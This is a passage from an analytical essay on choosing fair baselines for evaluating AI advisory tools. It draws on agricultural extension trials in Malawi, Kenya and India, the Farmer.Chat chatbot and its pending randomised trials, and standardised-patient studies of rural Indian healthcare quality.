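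The data broadly fit this. Rewarded peer farmers persuaded more people where villagers saw the peer farmers' farms as close in size to their own. Peer farmers with large families in the village did no better than others, and those who talked to their neighbours most often did worse. A later version of the paper, *Social Learning and Incentives for Experimentation and Communication* (BenYishay and Mobarak, 2019), adds that belonging to the same group, such as a church group, also seemed to help.

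But nobody randomly assigned villagers to similar or dissimilar advisers. The experiment establishes that five rewarded peer farmers got more people to adopt than one rewarded lead farmer, and is less conclusive about why. One rival explanation is that five people can do more than one. To check this, the researchers compared large peer-farmer villages with small lead-farmer villages, where the number of messengers per household was about the same, and rewarded peer farmers still came out 23 points ahead. That comparison accounts for the work per messenger, but not for the possibility that farmers want to hear from several people before they act, since nobody in a village with one lead farmer can know more than one trained messenger.

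Villagers rated peer farmers who were rewarded for passing on advice as more honest and more knowledgeable than unrewarded ones, apparently because they noticed the extra effort. The rewards could instead have made villagers suspicious of them.

### Did harvests improve?

In the dry districts, farmers harvested 298 kg more maize per hectare where peer farmers could earn a reward than where they couldn't, a gain of 18% over the average starting yield. Adjusting for differences in earlier yields reduces the gain to 179 kg, or about 11%. Both figures are averages over all the farmers in the village, most of whom never dug a pit. If the smaller gain came entirely from the roughly 10% who took up pit planting because of the rewards, their yields must have more than doubled.

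That is at the top of the range from earlier trials, and other changes on these farms, such as greater herbicide use, may have contributed. In a later Malawian experiment, Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021, *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*) estimated a gain of 44% for the farmers whom agents had trained. That figure seems safer, and it is still a large improvement for a family that lives on maize. Pit planting also took less labour than ridging, although people had expected it to take more.

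Composting spread further than pit planting but had no clear effect on harvests. The estimated gain of 66 kg per hectare was small enough to be chance. If the researchers had measured only how many farmers adopted each practice, composting would have looked more successful. A trial of an AI assistant could mislead in the same way if it counted only how many users followed the assistant's advice.

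BenYishay and Mobarak estimate that the peer-farmer scheme, which rewarded its messengers with seed, cost about $17 per household, including all their data collection, and produced $77 worth of extra maize per household in the first year in pit-planting villages. That return of 4.5 to 1 is based on the larger yield estimate. With the smaller one, the return would be about 2.7 to 1, which is still good.

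### One informed contact, or several?

Economists who study how a practice spreads often describe it as contagion. In simple contagion, a person needs only one informed contact to learn about something and pass it on. In complex contagion, a person needs several, usually at least two. For example, a farmer may ignore one cousin who recommends pits but take the idea seriously when a second person recommends them too.

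Beaman and colleagues explain why farming might work this way. Learning a technique takes time, and a farmer who asks about it has to admit that she doesn't know. If few people around her understand it, she is unlikely to learn enough to change her mind, so it makes sense for her not to try.

The difference strongly affects how far a technique spreads. Beaman and colleagues illustrate it with a network of eight farmers, two of whom receive training. If one informed contact is enough, 70% of the possible pairs of trainees would inform the whole network within two rounds of conversation. If people need two contacts, 40% of the pairs would inform nobody else, and even the best pairs would reach only three of the other six farmers. The agent's choice of trainees hardly matters under simple contagion, because the news soon reaches the well-connected people anyway, but under complex contagion a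 bad choice can stop the technique from spreading at all.

To find out which description fits Malawi, the researchers interviewed more than 80% of households in each of 200 villages and mapped who talked to whom about farming. Agents then trained two farmers per village in pit planting, and the only planned difference between villages was how those two were chosen. In 50 villages the agents chose them as they normally would. *Making networks work for policy* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2016), an earlier report from the project, describes this as typically asking village leaders for names. In another 50, researchers picked the pair that would spread the technique furthest if people need two contacts, usually two well-connected farmers who knew many of the same people. In 50 more they picked the best pair for simple contagion, usually one well-connected farmer and one on the edge of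 the network. In the last 50 they chose the pair using the distance between homes, a cheap substitute for the map of conversations.

By the third year, at least one person besides the trainees had planted in pits in 54% of the villages where agents chose the trainees, 85% of those where both trainees were well connected, and 73% of those in each of the other two groups. All three methods clearly beat the agents' usual choice, but the 12-point lead for well-connected pairs over the other two methods could be chance. The share of farmers using pits stayed low everywhere. In the second year it was 3.8% where agents chose and about 7.4% in both groups that relied on the network map. In the third year it was 7.5% where agents chose and 11% where both trainees were well connected, but by then that gap could also be chance.

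Beaman and colleagues conclude that pit planting had failed to spread at all in nearly half the villages where agents chose the trainees. That may be too pessimistic, because they surveyed only about 24 randomly chosen households per village besides the trainees and possible trainees. If 3% of a village's households had adopted pit planting, such a sample would miss all of them nearly half the time. The comparison between groups is more reliable, because the researchers sampled every group in the same way.

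They also tested directly whether a second contact matters, by comparing farmers in similar network positions whose contacts had or hadn't been trained. In the first year, farmers who knew both trainees were 6.2 percentage points more likely to know how to plant in pits than farmers who knew neither, while those who knew one were only 1.7 points more likely. The following year, the differences in adoption were 3.9 and 1.2 points, but the gap between them could be chance, and there was little sign of this pattern by the third year. Beaman and colleagues call their evidence consistent with complex contagion, and accept that training well-connected farmers may help for other reasons.

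If this is right, the same advice from the same source will have different effects depending on what the listener has already heard. A farmer who has heard about pits from one neighbour may start digging after hearing about them from someone else, while a farmer hearing about them for the first time may do nothing. An evaluator who tested the advice only on farmers who had never heard it before would conclude that it was useless.

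The researchers admit that mapping a whole village's conversations costs too much for a ministry to do routinely. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues tested a cheaper method in India by asking a few villagers who would be good at spreading news. The people named were well placed in the network, and news that started with them travelled further than news that started with randomly chosen villagers. When the people named passed on reminders about vaccination, more children were vaccinated. So villagers seem to know who the good messengers are, even if they couldn't map the network themselves.

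### What gets lost when people repeat advice

Each retelling can also change the advice. Suppose the maize farmer's cousin says that pits doubled his harvest, but that it was an unusual year and he only tried them on one small plot. By the time the story reaches her, she may hear only that pits double your harvest.

Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) tested this in online experiments with more than 5,000 people, reported in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (first circulated as "Lost in Transmission"). Some participants heard recorded forecasts about house prices in an American city and the revenue of a retail company, then recorded voice messages passing them on. The closer their message came to changing listeners' beliefs by as much as the original did, the better their chance of winning $20. The researchers varied whether each forecast was for a rise or a fall and how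 reliable it sounded. In some versions, an unreliable speaker hesitated, cited poor sources and admitted having no relevant qualifications. A separate group then listened to either an original or a retelling, and judged what the forecast was and how reliable it was.

Retellings conveyed most of the forecast but little about the speaker's reliability. Switching from a low forecast to a high one moved beliefs about what the speaker had predicted by 1.37 standard deviations among people who heard the originals and by 0.88 among people who heard a retelling, a loss of about a third. Switching from an unreliable speaker to a reliable one moved beliefs about reliability by 1.18 standard deviations in the first group and by only 0.12 in the second, a loss of about 90%. Only about a third of the retellings mentioned reliability at all. Graeber, Noy and Roth first described the loss of reliability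 information as about three times that of the claim itself. In a later version of the paper (2026), they describe it as more than twice as large and report that listeners' decisions became substantially less efficient.

Retelling made unreliable forecasts sound more credible and reliable ones less, until listeners could hardly tell them apart. A finding from years of field trials and a rumour from the market might therefore sound equally trustworthy by the time they reached the maize farmer. If a second retelling lost as much as the first, about 44% of the difference in the claim would remain, but only about 1% of the difference in reliability.

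When asked afterwards, the people who had retold the forecasts remembered well how reliable the forecasts were, and they rated this as just as important to pass on as the forecast itself. The reliability hadn't come to mind while they were talking. When the screen reminded them to mention both, they no longer left out reliability more than the forecast. A farmer who asked her neighbour "how do you know?" might therefore learn much of what he had left out, but in a large collection of everyday British conversations, people who asked for information almost never asked how reliable it was.

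The participants were strangers discussing economics, so the exact figures may not apply in a village. A farmer usually knows which neighbours exaggerate, and can sometimes check a claim in ways the participants couldn't.

### Seeing it in a neighbour's field

If a neighbour has tried a technique, a farmer can go and see how it worked. Timothy Conley and Christopher Udry studied this kind of learning among farmers in Ghana who were taking up pineapples, then a new crop for many of them. They recorded whom each farmer talked to about farming. When one of those contacts did surprisingly well, the farmer tended to shift towards the amount of fertiliser that contact had used. They found no such pattern for a crop that farmers already knew how to grow, which makes it less likely that neighbours were merely reacting to the same weather or prices.

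The Malawian peer farmers seem to have persuaded people partly in this way. In BenYishay and Mobarak's data, villagers adopted the technique more often where the peer farmers used it on their own land, even after allowing for how much teaching the peer farmers did. There was no such clear link for lead farmers, which makes sense if a poor farmer can learn little about her own land from a good crop on a rich man's. A farmer who sees the crop can also see how large the plot is and whether the ground is flat, details that are often lost when people pass on advice by speech. But one harvest is weak evidence, and a neighbour's lucky year can lead people to copy the wrong thing.

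Farmers don't always learn from one another even when they could. BenYishay and Mobarak cite work by Esther Duflo, Michael Kremer and Jonathan Robinson that found little sign of such learning. They suggest that studies disagree about how much farmers learn from each other partly because teaching takes effort and people often have no reason to teach.

### Neighbours and agents as a baseline

An evaluator who compared a good neighbour's answers with an assistant's on paper would miss some of what the neighbour provides. He farms the same soil under the same rain, so his advice has already worked in local conditions. The farmer he advises knows his record. He can also come back in three weeks to see whether the yellowing on a crop has spread. An extension agent could do the same with fewer households, but he has 2,450 to look after.

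His main weakness is that he can only pass on what has reached him, and new knowledge reaches villages slowly. Even in the Malawian villages with two well-connected trainees, only 11% of farmers were planting in pits after three years. Beaman and colleagues consider that a respectable pace, and point out that hybrid maize took ten years to spread through Iowa in the 1930s. But it is far too slow for dealing with a new pest that arrives this season. Rare problems are harder still, since a disease that strikes one field in a thousand may be new to everyone in the village. Advice by phone or chatbot is supposed to fill these gaps.

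Access to advice is also unequal. A ministry that works through lead farmers trains people with more land and schooling than most, and the Mozambican results suggest that women may learn less when the trained farmer is a man. An evaluator who interviewed only the best-connected farmers would overestimate the quality of the advice everyone else gets.

In these trials, the researchers chose a technique and tracked how it spread. They did not record how often a neighbour gives the right answer when a farmer brings him a problem, which is the y(a) that the formula for the mix of alternatives needs when *a* is the neighbour. The early knowledge tests give a rough minimum. A farmer in the comparison villages who asked a randomly chosen neighbour how big to dig the pits would have had about a 2% chance of finding someone who knew. But farmers don't ask at random, and if Banerjee and colleagues are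 right that villagers know who the good messengers are, they may also know whom to ask.

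## Does advice by phone or chatbot add to what farmers already hear?

Organisations were sending farmers advice by text message and recorded call years before chatbots existed. Trials of these services are a good guide to what information can do by itself, because the messages come without seed, loans or visits. The control groups mostly got no messages and kept relying on their usual neighbours, dealers and agents, so the trials measure what phone advice adds to those sources.

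Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach (2019), in *Realizing the potential of digital development*, pooled eight estimates from the early trials in India and sub-Saharan Africa and calculated that digital advice raised yields by about 4%. Four of the estimates come from services that worked purely by phone, such as texts to Kenyan sugarcane growers and recorded calls to Indian cotton farmers. The other four come from services that also involved people, such as staff who visited Ugandan farmers to show them videos. The visits cost more but didn't produce larger gains, although eight estimates are too few to rule out a modest difference.

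The review also reported that text messages raised the odds of buying a recommended input by 22%. That figure comes from an early version of a paper published in full in 2025, so the two publications shouldn't count as separate evidence.

### What six text-message programmes achieved

*Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) covers six programmes in Kenya and Rwanda with more than 128,000 farmers. A Kenyan public research agency ran one, two non-profits jointly ran two, and One Acre Fund, a social enterprise that sells farmers seed and fertiliser on credit, ran three. All six promoted agricultural lime, which makes acidic soil better for maize, and four also recommended particular fertilisers. Few farmers used lime, and only 32% of those who got no messages could name it as a remedy for acidic soil. The researchers assigned the messages at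 random and counted purchases using One Acre Fund's order records or discount coupons that farmers redeemed in shops.

The messages multiplied the odds of following the advice by 1.22, with a 95% interval of 1.16 to 1.29. Odds are the share of people who do something divided by the share who don't. If 10% of farmers would buy lime anyway, the odds are 0.10/0.90, or 0.111. Multiplying by 1.22 gives 0.136, and turning that back into a share gives

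0.136 / (1 + 0.136) = 11.9%.

"22% higher odds" means about two more buyers per 100 farmers. The interval for the share who buy runs from 11.4% to 12.5%. The same odds ratio would add 0.6 percentage points to a starting share of 3% and 4.5 points to a starting share of 32%. The direct estimate across the six programmes was also 2 percentage points, close to what unrewarded extension agents achieved with pit planting in Malawi.

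An effect this small is easy to miss in a small trial. In the smallest programme, with 773 farmers, the odds ratio for lime was 0.87, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.42. Someone who had run only that trial might have concluded that texts don't work, even though the result was also compatible with the average effect across all six programmes.

Even a small effect can be worth paying for. Three messages about lime cost 3 cents per farmer at the prices the medium-sized programmes paid. On average, farmers on the list bought 1.18 kg more lime than they otherwise would have, and Fabregas and colleagues estimate from field trials that this much lime adds about 25 cents to a farmer's profit. That is eight times the cost of the messages, or about 83 times at bulk prices of a tenth of a cent each. But nobody measured these farmers' harvests, and the estimate of extra lime is imprecise, with an interval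 from 0.10 to 2.27 kg. At the low end, the gain would be about 2 cents, which wouldn't cover three messages at the higher price. The calculation also leaves out the fixed cost of designing the programme, so it applies only to an organisation that can reach a great many farmers.

### Reminders, detail and conversation

Sending a message twice worked better than sending it once, but further repeats had no detectable effect. In one Kenyan programme, some farmers got messages that used soil tests from their area and gave more precise quantities. They learned more about lime than farmers who got general messages, but were not clearly more likely to buy it. A phone call from a field officer didn't clearly increase purchases either, and only 13% of farmers who could request a call did so.

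The effect had mostly faded by the following season, unless the farmers received texts again. The texts also worked about as well for farmers who already knew about the inputs as for those who didn't. Fabregas and colleagues take this as a sign that the texts worked partly as reminders.

This counts against chatbots, since detail and conversation are the main things they offer over a text message, but I think it does so less than it first appears to. The organisers chose the question that the lime messages answered, and the calls only went over the same information. A well-timed reminder about lime may not help a farmer who wants to know why her maize is turning yellow. Detail has also helped elsewhere. VoxDev's *Customised information improves agricultural extension uptake in Nigeria* (2022) describes a digital tool that raised yields by giving farmers site-specific fertiliser advice and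 the returns they could expect.

One Acre Fund's farmers, unlike most of the other farmers, already received intensive training in person. The texts still raised lime purchases in all three of its programmes, so a cheap message can influence what people buy even when they see an adviser regularly.

### Voice calls, apps and agents in India

About 42% of Indian farming households got technical advice from at least one source in the main season of 2019, according to figures cited in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026). *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found that only 25% of the rice farmers recruited for the study in the eastern state of Odisha sought information from government agents, and 5% used phones or the internet. Most relied on other farmers and on dealers, who have products to sell.

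Cole and colleagues offered half of the 13,675 farmers in their study a free voice service called Ama Krushi. It delivered recorded advice through weekly calls, suited to the farmer's crop, area and type of land. Farmers could also ring a hotline, record a question and hear a local agronomist's recorded answer within a few days. In the first season, the average farmer offered the service picked up 55% of the calls and spent about 28 minutes on the service.

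Over two years, rice yields rose by 1.74% and total harvests by 4.12%, but the effect varied a good deal with the weather. Where heavy rain had submerged fields in the first year, farmers with the service harvested 9% more than the control group. In places with too little rain in the second year, they were 21% less likely to lose more than half their crop. Where rivers flooded suddenly, the service made almost no difference. Timely advice may add more in unusual seasons because a neighbour's experience of ordinary ones is least useful then, but several of these comparisons were imprecise.

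Farmers reported the harvest figures themselves. Yields estimated from satellite images rose in the first year but not in the second, which Cole and colleagues attribute partly to outdated measurements of the planted area. Three of the four researchers work for, or sit on the board of, Precision Development, the non-profit that developed the service.

*Phygital extension drives climate-resilient smallholder transitions* (2026) reports a trial of whether people should deliver digital advice, covering 1,760 households in 160 villages in Uttar Pradesh. Advice came through an app in one of three ways: an agent used it on the farmers' behalf, farmers used it themselves, or the two were combined. Between 2023 and 2025, farmers who used the app directly or indirectly improved more than those in control villages. The gains came from less familiar practices, including intercropping and building banks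 of earth to hold back water, with little gain for familiar ones such as spreading manure and rotating crops.

We'd expect that pattern if the app mattered most where farmers could learn little from their neighbours. In the lime programmes, by contrast, prior knowledge made no clear difference. The comparison with control villages also doesn't show whether the agent was worth the extra money, which depends on how the three versions compared with one another.

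### How Farmer.Chat works

The best-studied AI chatbot for small farmers is Farmer.Chat, from the non-profit Digital Green. Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues (2024), in *Farmer.Chat*, describe how Digital Green's staff collect research papers, training manuals, lists of banned chemicals and farming videos that experts have checked. Software splits the material into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a farmer asks a question, the system finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. A language model then writes an answer from these passages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The answer can also include local weather or pest information. Farmers can type, speak or send a photograph, and can hear the answer in a local language.

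The retrieval step matters because general-purpose models tend to be vague. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) contrasts advice to "apply fertilizer appropriately" with an instruction that names the fertiliser, the amount per hectare and the days on which to apply it. But specific advice can still be wrong. TechSpot's *Farmer trusted AI after it gave good advice* (2026) reports that a 67-year-old farmer in China lost 25 acres of crops after following a chatbot's advice on weedkillers. We can't tell from one case how often this happens. Still, agronomists can check a text message before it goes to 100,000 people, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so the safety record of text messages isn't evidence that chatbots are safe.

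By 2024 the chatbot Farmer.Chat had served more than 15,000 farmers in four countries and received over 300,000 questions. Singh and colleagues reported that it successfully answered more than 75% of them and that users were satisfied with the answers. They didn't compare users' harvests with those of a control group. The chatbot's Kenyan users also included extension agents and lead farmers, so some of its advice reached other farmers through the advisers it might seem to replace.

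The research firm 60 Decibels later telephoned 450 Kenyan users for its *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), and 87% said they couldn't easily find a good alternative. But when the same people named their trusted sources of farming information, 45% chose friends, family or community members, 33% an extension worker and 25% a dealer. Many therefore had someone to ask, and probably took "alternative" to mean another app. They were also an unusual group of farmers, since 51% had been to a university, polytechnic or similar institution.

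60 Decibels' *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations* reports that two-thirds of users said they had acted on an answer, and 80% of those described an action that at least partly matched the chatbot's recommendation. Some would no doubt have done the same anyway. Self-reports can also mislead. In the lime programmes, surveys gave a larger effect than purchase records, and some farmers named a shop that hadn't stocked lime that season. The users' comments suggest that the chatbot sometimes replaces other advice and sometimes adds to it. One man said he no longer asks people for farming advice, while another checked the chatbot's recommendations with his local dealer before using them.

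### What the trials of farm chatbots will compare

Several randomised trials are under way. None of the four below had published results by early December 2026.

| Trial | What the control group gets | What the comparison will measure |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 600 villages | No new service | Farmer.Chat added to farmers' usual sources |
| Ethiopia, 317 kebeles | Agents and farmers without help to start using FarmerChat | The chatbot added to an agent's work, with or without direct use by farmers |
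| Nigeria, 240 villages | A chatbot that gives single-figure forecasts of returns | Information about risk added to a chatbot |
| Kenya, pilot through local agents | The agents' usual service | A chatbot that gives advice and also helps farmers and agents coordinate |

The larger Kenyan trial, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate and colleagues, 2025), is comparing four groups of 150 villages. One group gets Farmer.Chat, one gets a short video meant to raise farmers' aspirations, one gets both and one gets neither. In the Farmer.Chat villages, staff help people install the app and show them how to ask questions. Farmers in the control group can still get advice from neighbours, agents and dealers, and can presumably download a chatbot themselves. The trial therefore compares Farmer.Chat with the advice already available in Nakuru County, which may include some from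 AI. It runs until March 2027.

The Ethiopian trial is closer to how farmers already get advice. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (Abate and colleagues, 2026) compares three groups of kebeles, the smallest units of local government. Agents in 106 kebeles learn to use the chatbot FarmerChat. Agents in another 106 do the same and also encourage farmers with phones to use it, and 105 kebeles serve as controls. Comparing the first group with the controls will show whether agents do better with the chatbot than without it. Comparing the two chatbot groups will show what farmers gain from being able to ask it themselves.

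The Ethiopian trial's organisers expect to detect a change in farm revenue only if it is about 21% or more. Earlier phone services raised yields by around 4%, so the trial could easily miss a benefit of that size. It should be more sensitive to changes in practice, but how much more is unclear because the organisers' figures for fertiliser use appear inconsistent. They give the smallest detectable effect as 0.17 standard deviations, or 3.5 percentage points from a starting share of 45%. For a yes-or-no outcome at that share, 0.17 standard deviations is normally about 8.5 points.

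Everyone in the Nigerian trial gets a chatbot, so the trial won't show whether having one is better than having none. In *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026), the control group gets recommended fertiliser amounts, rainfall forecasts and a single estimate of the return. The other three groups also learn how much returns might vary. One of those three watches a video explaining risk, and another plays an investment game that prompts farmers to ask about risk. If all four groups do equally well, the chatbot may have helped all of them or none of them.

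The Kenyan pilot described in J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* works through local agents who supply seed and fertiliser as well as advice. Its chatbot answers farmers' questions and relays their needs to the agents. The pilot can't separate the benefits of these two functions, but the researchers plan a larger trial with a group that gets only the advice.

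### The same money spent on an agent

Even a clear success in Kenya would show only that Farmer.Chat was better than no new service. A county official may be choosing between the chatbot and another extension agent, and for that decision the baseline is what the agent would achieve for the same money.

In an invented example, $6,000 pays for either a chatbot for 6,000 farmers or enough of an agent's time to help 300. The agent persuades 30% of those 300, or 90 farmers, to adopt a better practice. The chatbot has to persuade at least 1.5% of its farmers to match that. If it persuades 3%, 180 farmers adopt the practice and the chatbot is the better purchase. If it persuades only 1%, 60 farmers do, and the money would have done more if spent on the agent. Researchers who compared the chatbot with no new service would still count that 1% as a success if their trial was large enough.

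The costs Fabregas and colleagues give for promoting lime show how much the choice of comparison can matter. The researchers compare text messages with field days, where farmers visit test plots, and with a scheme that paid One Acre Fund's field officers for each farmer who bought lime.

| Method | More farmers trying lime, per 100 reached | Cost per additional farmer | Additional farmers per $1,000 |
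|---|---|---|---|
| Three text messages | 2 | $1.50 | 667 |
| Field day | 3.8 | $38 to $46 | 22 to 26 |
| Payments to field officers | 13 | $1.88 | 532 |

The texts have the smallest effect of the three when each is compared with no new service, but the largest on an equal budget. However, spending $1,000 on texts gets 667 more farmers to try lime only if there are about 33,000 farmers to text. In a district with 1,000 farmers, texting everyone would cost $30 and add 20 lime users. Paying the field officers would add 130 for about $244, and spending the difference on more texts would probably not close the gap. An equal-budget comparison therefore has to account for how many people each service could reach. The payments also look cheap partly because One Acre Fund already employed the officers. Hiring a new agent would cost far more.

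A chatbot has hidden labour costs too. Almost half of the Kenyan users in 60 Decibels' survey first heard of Farmer.Chat through training, a demonstration, Digital Green's staff or an extension agent. If farmers need such an introduction before they use the app, the chatbot's budget should include the cost. None of the four trials has a group where the organisers spend the same money on more agents instead, but the organisers could report the full cost per farmer. An official could then compare the chatbot's results with those of agents in a similar place.

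She might also find that advice isn't the best thing to buy. Pethe imagines a Kenyan farmer who photographs her damaged maize and learns from an app that it has fall armyworm, a caterpillar that devastates crops across Africa. The app recommends a spray she can't afford. An agent who gave the same diagnosis and recommendation would leave the farmer no better off, but a voucher for the spray might save her crop.

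## How good is the care at a local clinic, drug shop or untrained healer?

Health researchers have measured how often a local source is right when someone brings it a problem, which the farming trials did not do. They send trained actors, called standardised patients, to describe the same made-up illness to many providers, and record what each provider does.

Much of this work comes from rural India, where a clinic is often one room run by someone who never studied medicine. For *Quality and Accountability in Healthcare Delivery* (2015), Das, Holla and colleagues surveyed the providers serving 100 villages in Madhya Pradesh, one of India's poorer states, and asked every household whom it had consulted in the past month. People with no medical training received 77% of the visits, and doctors with a medical degree received 4%. Even where a public doctor worked nearby and charged little or nothing,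 untrained providers received 60%. Most of them learned by assisting a doctor, according to LSHTM's *Are ‘informal providers’ a short-term fix for India’s primary healthcare system?* (2016), and they practise without a licence. The visit shares are close to what the formula for the mix of alternatives needs, but they leave out people who stayed at home or asked a relative.

### How standardised patients work

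The researchers first choose an illness that an actor can describe without showing signs of it. Das and colleagues used unstable angina (chest pain that can come before a heart attack), asthma, and dysentery in a two-year-old who has stayed at home. The actor opens with a complaint that fits several illnesses, and the provider can narrow them to one by asking the right questions. For example, an actor playing the child's father says his son has diarrhoea and asks for medicine. He describes the fever, the stools and the family's water supply only if the provider asks.

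The team then trained 22 local people for 100 to 150 hours to act as patients. The actors learned their parts, practised remembering everything the provider did, and rehearsed ways to avoid injections, because the needles might be dirty. They walked in unannounced, paid whatever the provider charged and kept any medicines. Within an hour of the visit, each actor answered a detailed questionnaire about it.

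For each visit, the researchers counted how many essential questions and examinations the provider had completed, checked whether any diagnosis was correct, and classified each medicine as correct, palliative (easing symptoms without treating the illness) or unnecessary. A provider who gave the right drug and two useless ones therefore counted as giving both correct and unnecessary treatment. Providers rarely noticed the actors. In a pilot in Delhi, doctors spotted fewer than 1% of the actors, even though the researchers had told them to expect one within six months.

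*Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) explains why other measures are weaker than sending actors to pose as patients. Medical records show the doctor's diagnosis but not whether it was right. An observer in the room can't tell either, and doctors may try harder when watched. Sicker patients may also seek out better doctors, which makes those doctors' results look worse than they are. With an actor, the researchers know which illness is being portrayed, and every provider sees the same case.

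Patient satisfaction is a poor guide too, because patients can see how long a provider spends with them but often can't tell whether the treatment is right. Das and colleagues found that private providers charged more for longer visits, more questions and more medicines. After accounting for such factors, they found no clear sign that providers charged more for treating the illness correctly.

The method is limited because actors can't fake a broken leg or a pregnancy and usually visit only once. They also describe their symptoms clearly, while real patients may ramble or leave things out, so the results may overstate the quality of care. The questionnaire also depends on the actors' memory. When researchers compared actors' recall with audio recordings, the correlation was 0.63. Das and colleagues call this very high, but it leaves room for error.

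### What the actors found in India

Jishnu Das and colleagues published the first large Indian study in 2012, covering 926 visits to 305 providers in rural Madhya Pradesh and in Delhi (James and Ramanathan, 2013, *Standardised patient study of primary healthcare services*). In Madhya Pradesh, 67% of the providers had no medical training and 11% had a medical degree. The average visit lasted 3.6 minutes. Providers gave a correct treatment 30% of the time and an unnecessary or harmful one 42% of the time. In Delhi, where the sample was not designed to be representative, 46% of treatments were correct.

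Correct diagnoses were much rarer. Providers in Madhya Pradesh offered a diagnosis in only a third of visits, and only 12% of those diagnoses were fully correct, according to the World Bank's *Shocking facts about primary health care in India, and their implications*. So only about four in every 100 actors were given a fully correct diagnosis. The care was better than this figure suggests, because a patient can get the right drug without hearing a diagnosis.

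The 2015 paper covers more than 1,100 visits in Madhya Pradesh and gives rates by condition. The table shows how often providers gave a correct treatment, even if they gave other treatments with it.

| Where the actor went | Unstable angina | Asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Typical public clinic | 3% | 38% |
| Typical private provider | 6% | About 47% |
| Public doctors, in their public clinics | 3% | 53% |
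| The same group of doctors, in private practice | 29% | About 64% |

The private figures for asthma are the public figure plus the researchers' estimate of the gap between the two. The researchers didn't score treatment for dysentery, because many providers reasonably asked to see the child first. But only 17% of typical providers asked what the stools were like, a basic question when a child may have dysentery.

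The angina figures are alarming, but they partly reflect a strict scoring rule. Das and colleagues did not count a referral as correct treatment, because they couldn't tell useful advice from an attempt to get rid of the patient. A village healer who told the actor to go to hospital at once would have failed, although that may be the best such a healer can do. An AI assistant scored by the same rule would fail for the same advice. Even so, only 14% of typical providers asked whether the chest pain spread, a standard question when a heart attack is possible.

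Whether the scoring rule counts unneeded drugs matters just as much. Only about 2% of actors portraying patients with angina or asthma got a correct treatment and nothing unnecessary. *The Market for Healthcare in Low Income Countries* (Banerjee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) pooled more than 5,000 visits from seven sites in India, China and Kenya and found that between 0% and 2% met this strict standard, compared with 10% to 50% under a rule that ignored unneeded medicines. An evaluator who applied the strict rule to an assistant and the lenient one to the local clinic would badly misjudge how they compare.

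### Does a medical degree help?

The 2012 paper, as quoted in The Hindu, reported only small differences between trained and untrained providers in how many essential questions they asked, and "no differences" in how often they diagnosed or treated correctly. James and Ramanathan are wary of the comparison because the actors knew which providers were qualified and may have recorded the untrained ones' efforts more fully. That could bias the count of questions, but it is less of a problem for treatment, because the actors brought the medicines back.

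The 2015 analysis suggests that the claim about treatment was too strong. Among providers in the same local market, and after adjusting for public or private sector, those with a medical degree were 31 percentage points more likely to treat angina or asthma correctly. The sample included only about 22 such doctors, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 14 to 48 points. These doctors were also 27 points more likely to give antibiotics, which neither illness calls for.

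Public clinics often lack even that advantage. Surveys found that 40% of India's public doctors were absent on a given day in 2010, and when the doctor is away, support staff often treat the patients. In the typical public clinics that the actors visited, 61% of the providers who saw them had no medical training. An evaluator comparing an AI assistant with a public clinic would often be wrong to assume that a doctor treats the patients there.

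### The same doctor in two clinics

Most of the public doctors in the area also ran private practices, although the state had banned this. Das and colleagues used this to separate the doctor's effect on care from the workplace's. They sent actors posing as asthma and dysentery cases to both the public and private practices of the same doctor, and chose at random which one would receive the actor posing as an angina case.

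The doctors spent 1.6 minutes with an actor in the public clinic and 3 minutes in private practice, where they also asked more of the essential questions. They gave correct treatment in 55% of the angina and asthma visits in private practice, compared with 38% in the public clinic. They gave unnecessary medicines about equally often in both places, in more than four out of five visits. Most of the clear gain in correct treatment came from angina, for which there were only 67 visits. The 11-point gain for asthma could be due to chance.

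Doctors earn more in private practice by attracting patients, while their public salary stays the same however few questions they ask. But they might also hold back in the public clinic to push patients towards their private practice. Das and colleagues think this unlikely, because doctors with private practices were no more likely than others to send actors away from the public clinic. That is fairly weak evidence, since a doctor can put patients off without formally sending them elsewhere. Whatever the reason, the baseline for judging an AI assistant can depend on whether the patient would otherwise see the same doctor in a public clinic or in private practice.

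### The know-do gap

Researchers can measure what providers know by describing a patient and asking how they would treat the case. They can also send an actor pretending to have the same illness and record what the provider does. The difference between the provider's answer and actions is called the know-do gap.

*The “Know-Do” gap in primary medical care* (Hammer, Das and Mohpal, 2016) compared how qualified doctors in Madhya Pradesh performed in a test and in practice. The doctors chose a wrong treatment in only 4% of test cases. When actors came to them with the same illnesses, they gave a wrong treatment in 36% of visits, not counting visits where the only error was prescribing unneeded medicines.

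This is a serious problem for anyone who compares an assistant with doctors by giving both the same exam. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that an assistant leads 80% of real patients to the right treatment. It would fall 16 points short of these doctors' exam score but beat their actual practice by about 16. An assistant has a similar gap of its own, between accuracy alone and accuracy in use, so the fair comparison is exam with exam or patients with patients. (Some newer audits put the actors' cases to chatbots as well.)

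The gap between knowledge and practice also appears in other illnesses and other countries. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019) reports a gap of 47 percentage points for tuberculosis in China and 62 in Delhi. Das and colleagues also cite 1991 research that found a marked gap among Dutch family doctors.

Banerjee and colleagues rule out overwork, at least in their samples, as the reason providers don't give treatments they know are right. Providers they watched for a full day spent four to eight hours in the clinic and less than one hour seeing patients. Money doesn't explain it well either, since private providers who made more effort earned more. The gap between what providers knew and what they did was also larger among those who knew more, so teaching them more would not close it by itself.

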